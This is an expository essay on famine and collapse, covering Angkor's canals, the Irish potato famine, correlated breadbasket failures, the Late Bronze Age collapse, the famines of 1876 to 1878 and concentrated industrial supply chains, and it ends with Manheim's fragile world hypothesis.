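Angkor, the capital of the Khmer empire, covered about 1,000 square kilometres in the 13th century. Sarah Klassen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 700,000 to 900,000 people lived there. *Provisioning an Early City* describes a low-density city with rice fields throughout, where temple communities controlled much of the water and labour. Over about 600 years, the Khmer built canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs that stored water for the fields and protected the centre from floods.

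Penny, Zachreson and colleagues (2018), in *The demise of Angkor*, investigated whether heavy floods could have made this system fail. They turned archaeological maps into a network of 1,013 channels and banks joined at 617 points, and estimated the capacity of each channel from its width. At every fork, water divides in proportion to the capacity of the channels below. The simulation then runs as follows:

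1. A flood raises the flow through the whole network, by a random amount in each channel.
2. The speed of the water in a channel is its flow divided by its capacity, v = f/c. Before the flood, v is 1 everywhere.
3. If v rises above 1/α, the water scours the channel and its capacity grows. If v falls below β, silt settles and the capacity shrinks. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean that channels erode or silt up more easily.
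4. The water divides again according to the new capacities, and the changes continue until the network settles.
5. Normal flow returns, and the researchers measure the damage, Q, as the average change in flow across the channels. Q is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if a single path carries all the water.

The danger comes from a feedback between erosion in one canal and silting in another. Suppose a fork divides 20 units of water evenly between two equal canals, and a flood scours one of them until it can hold 40 percent more. That canal now carries 11.7 units and the other 8.3. If the reduced flow lets silt settle in the smaller canal, its capacity shrinks and even more water goes to the larger one. Canals downstream of the smaller canal then silt up too.

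In the model, this feedback set in over a much wider range of α and β when floods were large, so damage rose abruptly with the size of the flood. Physical evidence fits this result. The Siem Reap canal eroded its bed to as much as eight metres below the surrounding land, most likely around 1350, and tree rings show very strong monsoons between two long droughts in the 14th and early 15th centuries. The model also predicts the worst damage near the river intakes, where archaeologists have found the deepest erosion.

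Penny and colleagues could not measure α and β for medieval canals. They also treated every mapped channel as part of a working system, although some may already have been out of use. Most importantly, they left out repair, even though a rich capital might have restored its canals. Buildings & Cities reports that the canals were never restored, probably because power was moving to smaller trading towns near the Mekong.

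*Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline* suggests that this move had begun before the canals failed. The study's sediment and pollen samples show that activity in the city centre fell from the early 1300s, and by the end of that century plants had overgrown the southern moat of Angkor Thom, the walled royal city. The floods may therefore have ruined a water system that the elite no longer had much reason to repair. Some Khmer stayed at Angkor, and no one has estimated how many others died or left.

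### Potatoes in Ireland

Poor Irish families could live on very small plots because an acre of potatoes fed roughly twice as many people as an acre of grain. By the 1841 census, Ireland had 8.2 million people, and about three million of them ate little besides potatoes. Many grew the Lumper, a variety that yielded well on poor soil. Farmers grow new potato plants from pieces of old tubers, so the Lumpers were almost genetically identical, and nearly all of them were vulnerable to the same diseases.

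That disease, *Phytophthora infestans*, reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop and at least three-quarters of the next. The 1847 crop was healthy but tiny, because hungry people had eaten their seed potatoes, and the blight returned in 1848. About a million people died, most of them from typhus, dysentery and other infections that spread among the starving. More than a million emigrated. The 1851 census counted 6.6 million people.

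Food left Ireland throughout the famine, as grain later left India during the famine of 1876 to 1878. According to the Irish meteorologist Austin Bourke, Ireland exported 284,000 tons of grain in 1846 and imported 197,000. In 1847, exports fell to 146,000 tons, and imports, mainly of maize, rose to 889,000. A ban on exports could not have replaced the lost potatoes, but it might have saved many lives in the winter of 1846 to 1847, before most of the maize arrived. Price also kept food from many labourers, who worked in return for a potato plot and had little or no money.

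The British government, which ruled Ireland, changed its relief policy several times. Robert Peel's ministry bought £100,000 worth of American maize in 1845, and few people starved that winter. His successor, Lord John Russell, relied on public works, which employed about 700,000 people by March 1847 at wages too low to buy enough food at famine prices. Soup kitchens fed about three million people a day in the summer of 1847. The government closed them within months, shifted the cost of relief to Irish taxpayers and refused help to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre of land.

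Historians disagree about how far free-market doctrine, prejudice against the Irish and the limits of a 19th-century state account for these decisions. The soup kitchens are strong evidence against the government, because they had shown that it could feed the hungry. The same blight struck the rest of Europe, causing perhaps 100,000 deaths there. Belgium lost a larger share of its potatoes than Ireland did in 1845, but its second year was milder and its people had more food besides potatoes. The Irish famine caused mass death without political collapse, since the British state went on governing.

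### Diminishing returns and elite extraction

Tainter objected to theories that attribute collapse to drought or exhausted soil. A failed harvest can cause hunger, but these theories don't explain why a society that had survived earlier failures broke down after this one. Granaries, canals and officials exist partly to cope with shortages, so he wanted to know why they had stopped working.

Tainter explained collapse by diminishing returns on complexity. People tend to choose the easiest solutions first, so each additional unit of resources that a society puts into complexity brings less extra benefit. The first canal waters the best land nearby, while the tenth carries water a long way to poor land and needs more labour and supervision. The total benefit may still be rising at that point. Once extra investment brings almost nothing, though, the society has little in reserve and its taxpayers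 gain little from supporting it, so it may break up in a drought that it would once have survived.

Rome was Tainter's main example. Early conquests paid for themselves in plunder, but the empire later had to pay for the defense of long frontiers with ordinary taxes. Emperors covered part of the cost by putting less silver in the coins, which were almost pure silver under Augustus and less than 5 percent silver by about 270 CE. Later governments taxed farmers so heavily that some gave up their land.

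Angkor fits this account fairly well, because centuries of additions had left its canals hard to maintain and dependent on one another. The account does not fit Neolithic villages, which had no officials to pay. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure the full burdens and benefits of complexity in an ancient state. That makes it easy to conclude after a collapse that returns must have been falling.

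Luke Kemp focuses more on who benefited. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls states and empires "Goliaths", hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest by force. Like Scott, he thinks grain made them possible, especially where rulers controlled the best weapons and their subjects had nowhere to flee. Over time, elites competed for status, took a growing share of the wealth and captured public institutions. Ordinary people became poorer and had less reason to defend the state, while elite factions fought one another. Inequality weakened these societies until a drought or an invasion could bring them down.

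Kemp draws on databases of hundreds of fallen states. In 2023, he and a team led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose for about two centuries after it was founded and then levelled off. This is some evidence that states weaken with age, but it fits Tainter's theory as well as Kemp's, because complexity and inequality can both build up over time. An earlier analysis of empires by the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found no effect of age. Inequality was also common in states that lasted for many centuries, so its presence alone can't explain why a particular state fell when it did.

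Kemp's account is more useful for explaining why some food systems failed. The archaeologist McGuire Gibson argued in 1974 that Mesopotamian farmers knew they had to rest their fields, but that states wanting more grain pushed them to shorten the fallow, which let salt build up in the soil. In Ireland, many tenants grew grain or raised pigs to pay the rent and ate the potatoes. When the potatoes rotted, they still needed the grain and pigs for the rent.

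### Adaptation and the societies that survived

Some scholars object to the idea of collapse itself. In *Questioning Collapse* (2010), Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee brought together archaeologists and historians who disagreed with Diamond and argued that past societies had usually changed rather than vanished. Millions of people still speak Maya languages, for instance. In 2012, the geographer Karl Butzer accepted that states break down but thought that environmental shocks seldom caused this alone. In his view, they set off or worsened crises that also involved poor leadership, war or lost trade, and recovery was common. Egypt, for example, reunified after the Old Kingdom fell. *From village to state, and back again* traces a similar pattern in Sri Lanka, where Anuradhapura was the capital for almost 1,500 years. After it declined, other capitals rose and fell on the island until the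 19th century.

These critics are right that a people can outlast its government, but a society can collapse even when its people survive. The southern Maya permanently lost their kings and cities, even though Maya farmers survived elsewhere. Describing a society as adapting can also obscure how many people died. Irish society adapted after 1845, partly through emigration and later marriage, but a million people died in the famine.

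Much of the evidence for environmental collapse is also weak because it comes mainly from societies that collapsed. Suppose 100 societies suffer a severe drought and 10 of them collapse. A researcher who studies only those 10 finds a drought every time and may conclude that droughts destroy societies, even though 90 survived the drought. If 10 percent of similar societies without a drought also collapsed over the same period, the drought may have made no difference. A fair test therefore has to include societies that survived a drought and societies that never had one, but archaeologists have studied both much less than famous collapsed societies.

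The historian Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on climate and history had focused too much on disaster. They collected examples from two cold periods, one in the sixth century and the other between the 13th and 19th, in which communities had coped by trading, migrating, reforming their institutions or taking advantage of the new conditions. In parts of the eastern Mediterranean, for example, winters became wetter in the sixth century and farming expanded. Because these cases were chosen for their resilience, they have the opposite bias, and can show that survival was possible but not how often it happened.

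A few of the comparisons needed for such a test already exist. Chichén Itzá outlasted Uxmal through the same droughts, and the population at Itzan fell without a clear local drought. Shennan and colleagues included regions whether or not they had suffered a bust. On this evidence, a crop failure could start a crisis, but the outcome depended heavily on what other food people could get and what their rulers did. It also depended on how much time people had. Mesopotamian farmers had generations to replace wheat with barley, whereas Irish families could lose a year's food in a few weeks and had to find more from outside.

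## Why most agricultural failures stayed regional

For most of history, a ruined harvest in one region left the fields of other regions untouched. Bad weather and crop diseases seldom reached every farming region at once, and distant regions relied on one another for very little. Trade can make regions more dependent on one another, but it doesn't make the rains fail in Iowa and the Punjab in the same summer.

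### Barriers between farming regions

People domesticated plants independently in several parts of the world: wheat and barley in the Near East, rice and millet in China, maize in Mexico, potatoes in the Andes and sorghum in Africa. Most crop diseases attack one crop or a few close relatives, so a disease of Andean potatoes could not have harmed Chinese rice even if it had crossed the Pacific. This protection weakened after 1492, when ships began to carry crops between continents. Potatoes reached Europe in the 16th century, and the blight that led to famine in Ireland followed in the 1840s.

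Farmers also got their seed, oxen and tools locally, so a drought 200 miles away could not stop them from sowing. Over the centuries, farmers in each district had selected their own crop varieties, and a disease that ruined one variety often spared another.

Grain was so heavy that it was expensive to move far by land. In 301 CE, the Roman emperor Diocletian capped the charge for a wagonload at 20 denarii a mile. The historian A. H. M. Jones calculated that a load of wheat worth 6,000 denarii would double in price over 300 miles, and that shipping grain the length of the Mediterranean cost less than carting it 75 miles. A merchant 300 miles from a famine would lose money by carting wheat there unless it sold for at least twice the price at home. When the price difference was smaller, he had no reason to send grain, so the famine did not raise bread prices in his own district.

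Most agricultural failures stayed regional because a drought or a wet summer usually covers only part of a continent. Heavy rain ruined harvests across northern Europe between 1315 and 1317, but much of the Mediterranean still had grain to sell. The largest volcanic eruptions are an exception because they cool the whole planet. *Multiple breadbasket failure*, a page from ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after global disasters, describes food shortages and riots across Asia, Europe and North America after Mount Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815. It estimates that the chance of an eruption at least that large is about one in six per century.

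When harvests failed for several years, people could sometimes leave. A long drought began in the Mesa Verde region of the American Southwest in 1276. By about 1300, its farmers had gone, many of them to the Rio Grande valley in what is now New Mexico. Leaving saved lives if the refugees found spare land or people willing to take them in, but in large enough numbers they could spread the crisis to the places they reached.

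### What isolation cost

The barriers that protected outsiders also kept food from the people whose harvest had failed. In a 2021 essay for Econlib, the geographer Pierre Desrochers lists the precautions subsistence farmers took. They grew several crops at once, worked plots on both the river plain and the hillside, and kept animals they could eat or sell in a bad year. If the winter wheat failed, Mediterranean farmers could still sow millet or beans, which ripen quickly. These methods spread risk within a district but helped much less when a drought covered all of it.

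Access to the sea made a large difference to how well a city could withstand a food shortage. In about 370 CE, famine struck Caesarea, an inland city in what is now Turkey. Gregory of Nazianzus, a bishop who described the famine, observed that coastal cities could bear shortages because, unlike inland cities, they could export their surplus and import what they lacked.

A rough comparison of two Flemish cities during the famine of 1315 to 1317 suggests that trade saved lives. Bruges, which had access to the sea, bought grain from southern Europe and sold it to its citizens below cost. It lost about 5 percent of its people in 1316, while inland Ypres lost about 10 percent. Ypres also had many poor textile workers, so imports may not account for the whole difference.

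Desrochers argues that railways and steamships ended widespread hunger in the richer economies of the 19th century, because merchants could for the first time move large quantities of food cheaply over land as well as water. He is defending long-distance trade, and he gives transport nearly all the credit. Wages and farm yields also rose in those countries, which helped people buy food in bad years, but higher wages could not have saved an inland town that had no grain to buy.

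### How pooling harvests reduces risk

Trade helps because one region's good harvest can make up for another's bad one. Suppose n regions each grow the same amount of grain in a normal year. Let s be the standard deviation of each region's harvest, which measures its typical swing above or below normal. Let r be the correlation between any two regions, which is 0 if their harvests vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in step. The standard deviation of the average harvest is then

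s × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

This formula comes from the variance of the regions' total. Each of the n regions contributes its own variance, s², where s is the standard deviation, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different regions contributes a covariance of rs². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the formula.

The table applies the formula to 20 regions whose harvests each have a standard deviation of 15 percent. The last column assumes that harvests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

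| Correlation between regions | Standard deviation of the average harvest | How often the average falls at least 10% below normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | about 1 year in 700 |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | about 1 year in 25 |
| 0.3 | 8.7% | about 1 year in 8 |
| 1 | 15% | about 1 year in 4 |

A modest correlation between regions removes much of the benefit of combining them, and adding more regions does little to restore it. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 regions to an unlimited number would only reduce the standard deviation from 8.7 to 8.2 percent. Greater differences in weather among the 20 regions would reduce it more.

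Real harvests don't fit the formula's assumptions. *Climate and global crop production shocks*, a report by Challinor, Elliott and colleagues for a taskforce commissioned by the UK government, found that very bad years for maize are more common than a bell curve would predict. Regions also differ in how much they grow. In the 2000s, the United States grew 39 percent of the world's maize and China 20 percent. If national harvests were equally variable and independent of one another, the world's maize supply would be only about as stable as if five countries grew equal shares of it.

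The formula also describes the total harvest, and a stable total helps hungry people only if food can reach them. The world's total harvest was probably fairly stable in the Bronze Age too, but surplus millet in China could not relieve a crop failure in Mesopotamia.

### Crop shocks since 1961

In *The largest crop production shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) measured how far these failures cancel out. They converted United Nations harvest figures for 27 major crops in 197 countries from 1961 to 2023 into calories and totalled them for each country. They then fitted a smooth trend to each country's output, using the seven years on either side of every year. They counted a year as a shock if output was below both the trend and the previous year's output.

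The worst shock in each country averaged 29 percent, ranging from 80 percent in Botswana to typically between 5 and 15 percent in Asia and central Europe. Drought was the most common cause. Madagascar, where locusts destroyed crops in 2013, was the only country whose worst year was caused by pests or disease. This is partly because the study combines many crops, and most pests and diseases damage only a few.

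Percentage losses were much smaller over larger areas. Shocks above 5 percent hit at least one country every year and at least one continent every 1.8 years on average, but they hit the world as a whole only once in 63 years, when output fell by just over 5.5 percent in 1988. Drought cut United States output by 29 percent that year. The country grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories, so its loss alone was enough to account for the global fall. Combining all crops also made the global loss smaller, since maize production alone fell by about 12 percent worldwide that year, according to Challinor and colleagues.

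The 29 percent average gives tiny island states the same weight as India, and small countries tend to have more variable harvests. The method also detects sudden losses better than slow ones, because a decline over many years also lowers the trend. The record starts just after China's famine of 1959 to 1961 and well after the world wars. Jehn and colleagues cite estimates that food available per person worldwide fell by 5 to 12 percent during the Second World War. Many European countries lost 20 to 40 percent of their production.

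Even with these limits, the study shows that crop losses could stay regional without isolation. About a quarter of the world's food now crosses a border, yet global production has rarely fallen far below its trend, mainly because bad years in some places coincide with good years in others. Much of Africa, for example, tends to have good harvests when the rest of the world has poor ones, and vice versa. Some of this comes from opposite rainfall patterns, and some from wars and economic crises unrelated to the weather elsewhere. Such offsets can disappear. Brazil's harvests moved against the global trend over the whole period but with it between 2003 and 2023.

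### When several breadbaskets fail together

Most crop records cover too few years to show how often several major growing regions fail in the same year. For *Climate variability and simultaneous breadbasket yield shocks*, Anderson, Baethgen and colleagues (2023) therefore assembled maize and wheat records from 25 countries, some going back to 1900. They grouped the records into nine breadbaskets for each crop and defined a major shock as a yield at least 10 percent below the expected level.

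From 1930 to 2017, at least three of the nine maize breadbaskets had a major shock in the same year about 10 percent of the time. For wheat, the figure was about 18 percent. Five or more had major shocks together in only 1 percent of years for maize and 2 percent for wheat.

Simultaneous shocks were less frequent between 1975 and 2017 than between 1931 and 1975, although damaging heat and drought became more common after 2000. The statistical evidence for the decline is fairly weak (p < 0.1), but the decline appears for both crops and with several variations in method. However, the study excluded the affected regions during the world wars. It also measured yield per hectare on a fixed area of farmland, so it would not count fields that farmers never planted.

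Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Observed trends in multiple breadbasket yield shocks*, found a similar decline over the past six decades and separated its causes. Extreme heat became a greater danger, but changes in rainfall and fewer very cold days offset it in many regions. Climate shocks became less frequent for wheat and soybeans and stayed about as frequent for maize. Risks from other sources, such as pests and poor management, fell in nearly every breadbasket. Some of today's stability may therefore depend on farmers' continued access to irrigation, pesticides and other inputs.

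The climate links distant harvests. In an El Niño, the tropical Pacific warms and rainfall shifts across much of the world. Anderson and colleagues found that it tends to reduce maize yields in South Africa, India and northern China but raise them in the American Midwest and south-eastern South America, so the effects partly cancel out. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects winter weather, is worse for wheat. Its negative phase makes simultaneous shocks more likely in northern Europe, northern China and the southern Great Plains of the United States.

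An often-repeated forecast, sometimes credited to Rivington and colleagues (2015), gives an 80 percent chance that extreme weather will cut global food production by 10 percent at some point this century. ALLFED attributes the forecast to a UK government study and explains that the 80 percent figure compounds a low annual risk. If that risk is the same every year, it is about 1.6 percent, or one such shock every 63 years on average.

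Jehn and colleagues found no 10 percent shock in 63 years, but that doesn't refute the forecast, because an annual risk of 1.6 percent would still leave a 36 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The crop models that Challinor and colleagues used are a better check. The modelled loss in a 1-in-200-year event was about 8.5 percent for the world's four main crops in the 20th-century climate, so a 10 percent loss should have been rarer still. The models also suggest that a loss once expected every 100 years could happen every 30 years by the middle of this century. The 80 percent forecast is therefore plausible only if the risk rises substantially, and the same report said that nobody had yet quantified the risk of simultaneous breadbasket failures.

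Warming may make simultaneous crop failures more common than they have been recently, particularly for maize. Eco-Business' *Climate change could heighten risk of global food production ‘shocks’* describes a 2018 study in which Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10 percent of their production in the same year. The chance was close to zero in the present climate, but 7 percent with 2°C of warming and 86 percent with 4°C. The researchers assumed that plant breeders would not develop more heat-tolerant maize, so these figures are probably too high if breeding succeeds.

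How many people go hungry depends heavily on where harvests fail. Food Security Portal's *Will extreme weather lead to multiple breadbasket failures* describes how Will Martin and two colleagues at the International Food Policy Research Institute modelled a 25 percent loss of yield in two sets of regions. When the loss hit North America and Europe, world food prices rose by 10 to 14 percent, and 25 million more people in eastern and southern Africa became undernourished. When it hit South Asia and eastern and southern Africa, prices rose by only about 6 percent, but the number of undernourished people worldwide rose by 160 million because poor farmers in those regions lost both their food and their income. Trade spread part of the loss, but most of the hunger stayed near where the crops failed.

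### The connected states of the Late Bronze Age

The states around the eastern Mediterranean were much less isolated than most farming societies. In the 13th century BCE, Mycenaean Greece, the Hittite empire in Anatolia, Egypt, Cyprus and the Syrian port of Ugarit traded copper, tin, luxury goods and grain. Their rulers exchanged letters and gifts, and some married into one another's families. Within a few decades of 1200 BCE, the Hittite empire had broken up, fire had destroyed many Mycenaean palaces, and attackers had left Ugarit in ruins.

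The archaeologist Eric Cline argued in *1177 B.C.* (2014) that drought, earthquakes, invasions and rebellions together brought down the Late Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean, and that the states' dependence on one another made each crisis worse. In 2022, Luke Kemp and Cline analysed the collapse as a case of systemic risk. They mapped the links between the states as a network and argued that it relied on a few well-connected centres, so losing several in quick succession could have disrupted the rest.

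Drought is the best-dated part of this explanation. In 2023, Sturt Manning and colleagues studied juniper timbers from Gordion, in central Anatolia. In dry years, trees grow narrower rings and close the pores in their leaves to save water, which raises the share of the heavy isotope carbon-13 in the new wood. The ring widths and carbon-13 levels indicate an unusually severe drought from 1198 to 1196 BCE, give or take three years. Grain stores could carry a kingdom through one bad harvest, but three in a row could have left it unable to feed its army. The Hittites abandoned their capital, Hattusa, around this time or soon after.

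Before the collapse, trade had been keeping the Hittites fed. The pharaoh Merneptah recorded sending grain by ship to keep their land alive. In a letter found at Ugarit, a Hittite official demanded a ship to carry about 450 tonnes of grain and called it a matter of life or death. Such imports would have helped in a short drought, but they also made the Hittites more vulnerable when fighting and piracy made the sea unsafe.

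It is hard to show that the failure spread from one state to the next. In a cascade, each state should fall after losing a partner it relied on, but archaeologists can date most of the destruction only to within a decade or more. A drought across the region could also have weakened several states separately, which would make this partly a common-cause failure. The Gordion trees can't settle this because they record the weather only in central Anatolia.

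Links between states probably turned a Hittite crisis into a wider one, but the damage was still limited. Egypt survived, though weakened, and Phoenician ports such as Tyre later prospered. China's Shang dynasty, which had no significant trade with the Mediterranean, continued. Greece lost its palaces, its writing and probably many of its people, but the remaining farmers could grow barley without palaces or imported tin.

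### The famines of 1876 to 1878

In the late 1870s, famine struck India, northern China and north-eastern Brazil at almost the same time. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), the historian Mike Davis collected estimates of roughly 6 to 10 million deaths in India, 10 to 20 million in China and up to a million in Brazil. Deepti Singh and colleagues concluded in 2018 that natural variations in the oceans, including an exceptionally strong El Niño in 1877 and 1878, were the main cause of the droughts behind these famines. The crop failures therefore had a common cause in the weather, and the Indian failure did not cause the Chinese one.

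In northern China, many people starved because food could not reach them. Shanxi province lies behind mountains, and relief grain piled up at the port of Tianjin while carts and pack animals struggled over the passes. Earlier Chinese governments had kept large public granaries for such emergencies, but decades of rebellion and fiscal trouble had left many nearly empty.

India already had thousands of miles of railway, but trains could take grain out of a hungry district as easily as bring it in. Merchants sent it wherever buyers paid most, and prices rose even in districts with adequate harvests. Landless labourers had lost their work along with the crops, so many could not afford the food on sale nearby. Lord Lytton, the British viceroy, refused to interfere with the grain trade. His envoy to the famine districts, Richard Temple, cut the daily ration on some relief works to about a pound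 of grain for men doing heavy labour.

Davis reports that India exported a record 6.4 million hundredweight of wheat in 1877–78. That is about 325,000 tonnes, enough to feed 1.6 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Keeping it in the country could have saved many lives, but the famine affected tens of millions of people, and much of the wheat came from the north, while the worst hunger began in the south. The government would also have had to import food and give it to people who had no money.

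When drought threatened Bihar in 1873 and 1874, Temple imported nearly half a million tonnes of rice from Burma and distributed relief generously, and very few people starved. His superiors criticised the expense, and he was much stricter in 1877. The Bihar drought was smaller, so its low death toll does not show how well the same policy would have worked three years later. But the relief effort shows that officials knew how to use the railways for relief and had access to food from a region with a surplus.

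Over a longer period, railways do seem to have made Indian famines less severe. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson compared districts before and after the railway reached them and found that poor rains led to much less severe famine once a line was open. Part of the improvement may have come from the relief rules the government introduced in the 1880s. Even with these rules and far more track, millions more people died in the droughts at the end of the century. Many of them were still too poor to buy the grain that the trains could carry.

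## How industry ties distant populations to the same inputs

Railways and steamships tied regions together through the grain trade, and industry has since tied them together through the things farmers need to grow grain, such as fertiliser, fuel, machines and electronics. A country can therefore depend on mines and factories abroad, as Britain does for its bread, even if it grows all its own wheat.

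### The inputs to one loaf

In *The environmental impact of fertilizer embodied in a wheat-to-bread supply chain*, Goucher, Bruce and colleagues (2017) measured the inputs needed to make an 800-gram wholegrain loaf from British wheat, using records from a high-yielding farm, a mill in Bradford and a bakery in Manchester. Each loaf needed 0.72 square metres of land, which produced 688 grams of grain. The farmer spread 42 grams of ammonium nitrate, 11 grams of phosphate fertiliser and 6 grams of potassium fertiliser on that land, then added 3 millilitres of liquid ammonium nitrate shortly before harvest to raise the grain's protein content. The mill and bakery together used 0.16 kilowatt-hours of electricity per loaf, and the ovens burned gas.

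The ammonium nitrate begins as natural gas. The 42 grams contain about 14.5 grams of nitrogen, and making enough ammonia to supply it takes roughly 16 litres of gas. Britain closed its last ammonia plant in 2023, so its fertiliser makers now import ammonia. Factories make phosphate fertiliser by dissolving rock in acid. They make the acid from sulphur, and most of the world's sulphur comes from processing plants that remove it from oil and gas. Potassium fertiliser, or potash, comes from salt deposits in a handful of countries.

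Tractors, combine harvesters and lorries run on diesel, and filling stations need electricity to pump it. The farm also used electricity to dry its grain. British power stations generate more than a quarter of the country's electricity from gas, so the loaf depends on gas in at least three ways, through the fertiliser, the electricity and the oven. A gas shortage could disrupt all three at once.

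Farm machines need bearings, filters and hoses, and a modern combine won't run without the chips in its engine controls. Many of these parts, and much of the fertiliser and fuel, reach Britain by sea. Farmers often buy fertiliser on credit months before they sell the wheat, so bread production also depends on banks and their payment systems. Supermarkets order bread with software, and most card payments go through Visa or Mastercard.

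In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim compares a modern farm with an older one that relied on a family, a blacksmith and draught animals. If the older farm lost one of these, it could often borrow from a neighbour, who usually had different troubles. Neighbouring farms today may use the same satellite positioning, remote servers and ordering software, and so lose them on the same day. Manheim thought this risk was probably not yet critical. Some inputs are also needed much more urgently than others. A shop can take cash for a few days if card payments fail, but a wheat field that gets no nitrogen in spring will yield less that summer, and its grain may hold too little protein for some kinds of bread.

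### How few suppliers there are

Ten suppliers offer little protection if one of them makes nearly everything. Economists allow for this by squaring each supplier's share of the market and adding up the results. One divided by that sum gives the effective number of suppliers:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is 4 when four suppliers each have a quarter of the market, and 1.2 when one supplier has 90 percent and another has the remaining 10. In the 2024–25 season, Brazil grew about 40 percent of the world's soya beans, the United States 28 percent and Argentina 12 percent, which gives a worldwide N of about 4.

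Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) note in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that five countries (China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil) grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soya beans. These four crops supply about 60 percent of the calories people eat. Countries that import food, though, depend more on the largest exporters than on the largest growers. China and India eat nearly all the wheat they grow, and the most important wheat exporters in 2022 were Australia, the United States, France, Canada and Russia. Soya exports come mainly from Brazil and the United States, and India exports the most rice.

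The industrial inputs are more concentrated in some cases and less in others.

| Product | Main suppliers | Time needed to replace a large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | China makes about 30%; Russia, the United States and India make roughly 8–10% each | Months, if other plants have spare capacity and gas |
| Potash | Canada, Russia and Belarus mine about two-thirds | Years, if it takes a new mine |
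| Phosphate rock | China mines nearly half; Morocco has about two-thirds of known reserves | Years, if it takes a new mine |
| Large power transformers | A limited number of specialised factories; the United States imports about 80% of its supply | Average wait of more than two years for a new unit in 2025 |
| Most advanced chips | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% | Several years for a new factory |

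Nitrogen is the fertiliser crops can least do without for a season. Many countries make it, but importers rely heavily on a smaller group that includes the Gulf states. Potash comes from fewer places, but many soils hold enough potassium for farmers to cut back for a year or more. In 2022, Belarus lost its export route through Lithuania, and its potash exports roughly halved. Prices soared and many farmers used less potash, but the world's cereal harvest barely changed. A loss lasting ten years could affect harvests more.

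Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and each can weigh hundreds of tonnes. If one fails, the grid operator can usually fit a spare or reroute power during the two-year wait for a replacement, but that wait would matter a great deal if hundreds failed in the same week. Advanced chip production is the most concentrated in the table, but tractors and grid controls mostly use older chip designs, which factories in several countries make. Losing TSMC would therefore halt production of new phones and AI servers long before it stopped a harvest.

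### Suppliers that share a supplier

Buyers may depend on a chokepoint they don't know about, and market shares can't reveal it. In early 2011, carmakers bought metallic paint from several companies, so they seemed to have alternatives if one failed. But the paint companies all got a glittering pigment called Xirallic from the German firm Merck, which made it at a single factory in Onahama, Japan. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March closed the factory. According to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011), Chrysler restricted orders for ten colours, and Ford cut back on "tuxedo black" and three shades of red.

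Suppliers that share a source can be much more likely to fail together. Suppose a carmaker buys from three paint companies, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three also rely on one pigment factory with a 2 percent chance of failing, the carmaker's risk of losing them all rises to about one in 50. Adding a fourth paint company that uses the same factory would barely reduce that risk.

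Japan's economy ministry drew a similar lesson from the disaster, contrasting a stable pyramid of suppliers with a fragile diamond in a slide that the Open Markets Institute's *The Open Markets Primer on Economic Interdependence, Industrial Supply Chains, and Shocks* describes. In a pyramid, each manufacturer's suppliers have many suppliers of their own, while in a diamond the chain widens and then narrows to a few firms that everyone above them shares. Companies can create a diamond by diversifying their suppliers. Stanford GSB (2014) reports that Kostas Bimpikis and two colleagues found that firms doing this could end up with overlapping sources, which raises the risk for the whole industry.

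Few companies know their supply chains well enough to see that they depend on the same inputs as others. *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (Sheffi and Lynn, 2014) describes how General Motors searched for parts at risk after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Three days after the disaster, its staff had found 390. The count kept rising for eleven weeks, to 5,850, because suppliers often keep their own sources secret or don't know who is further up the chain.

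Food supplies can also depend on hidden shared inputs. In September 2021, high gas prices led CF Industries to stop its two British fertiliser plants, which also supplied about 60 percent of Britain's food-grade carbon dioxide. Slaughterhouses use this by-product to stun pigs and poultry, and packers use it to keep meat fresh. Within days, meat producers warned of shortages, and the government paid the company to restart one plant.

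Yet the pigment is a poor example of a dangerous chokepoint, because customers could buy a car in another colour during the shortage. CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* reported that Merck restarted the factory on 8 May, expected normal output in June and planned a second production site in Germany. Sheffi and Lynn reserve the term "systemic" for a widespread, lasting shortage with no substitute, and they doubted that one had ever occurred. General Motors worked around its missing parts with no significant effect on production. When Hurricane Katrina closed the only American factory making Folgers coffee, shops sold rival brands instead.

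A fire at a German chemical plant in 2012 came closer to causing a systemic failure. The plant made nearly half the world's supply of an ingredient for nylon 12, the only material that carmakers had approved for brake lines and fuel systems. Engineers approved alternatives quickly enough to keep the assembly lines running, but they had working laboratories, telephones and transport, and could turn to other chemical plants. Such recoveries are good evidence that an industry can survive losing one factory, but weaker evidence about a failure that also disables the people and equipment needed for repairs.

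### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim developed these concerns into a general claim about technology, building on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom's hypothesis holds that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world is governed far more effectively. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys its inventors by default. Manheim suggested that a society could be in danger without drawing a black ball, because useful technologies may together form a system too fragile to last. He hypothesised that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

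The hypothesis rests on three assumptions about individual systems, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any one of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, transport or communications, new technology continues to raise efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth keeps absorbing human effort and never produces such abundance that people can easily afford to make everything robust.
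3. Fragility remains hard to detect, so some failures come as a surprise.

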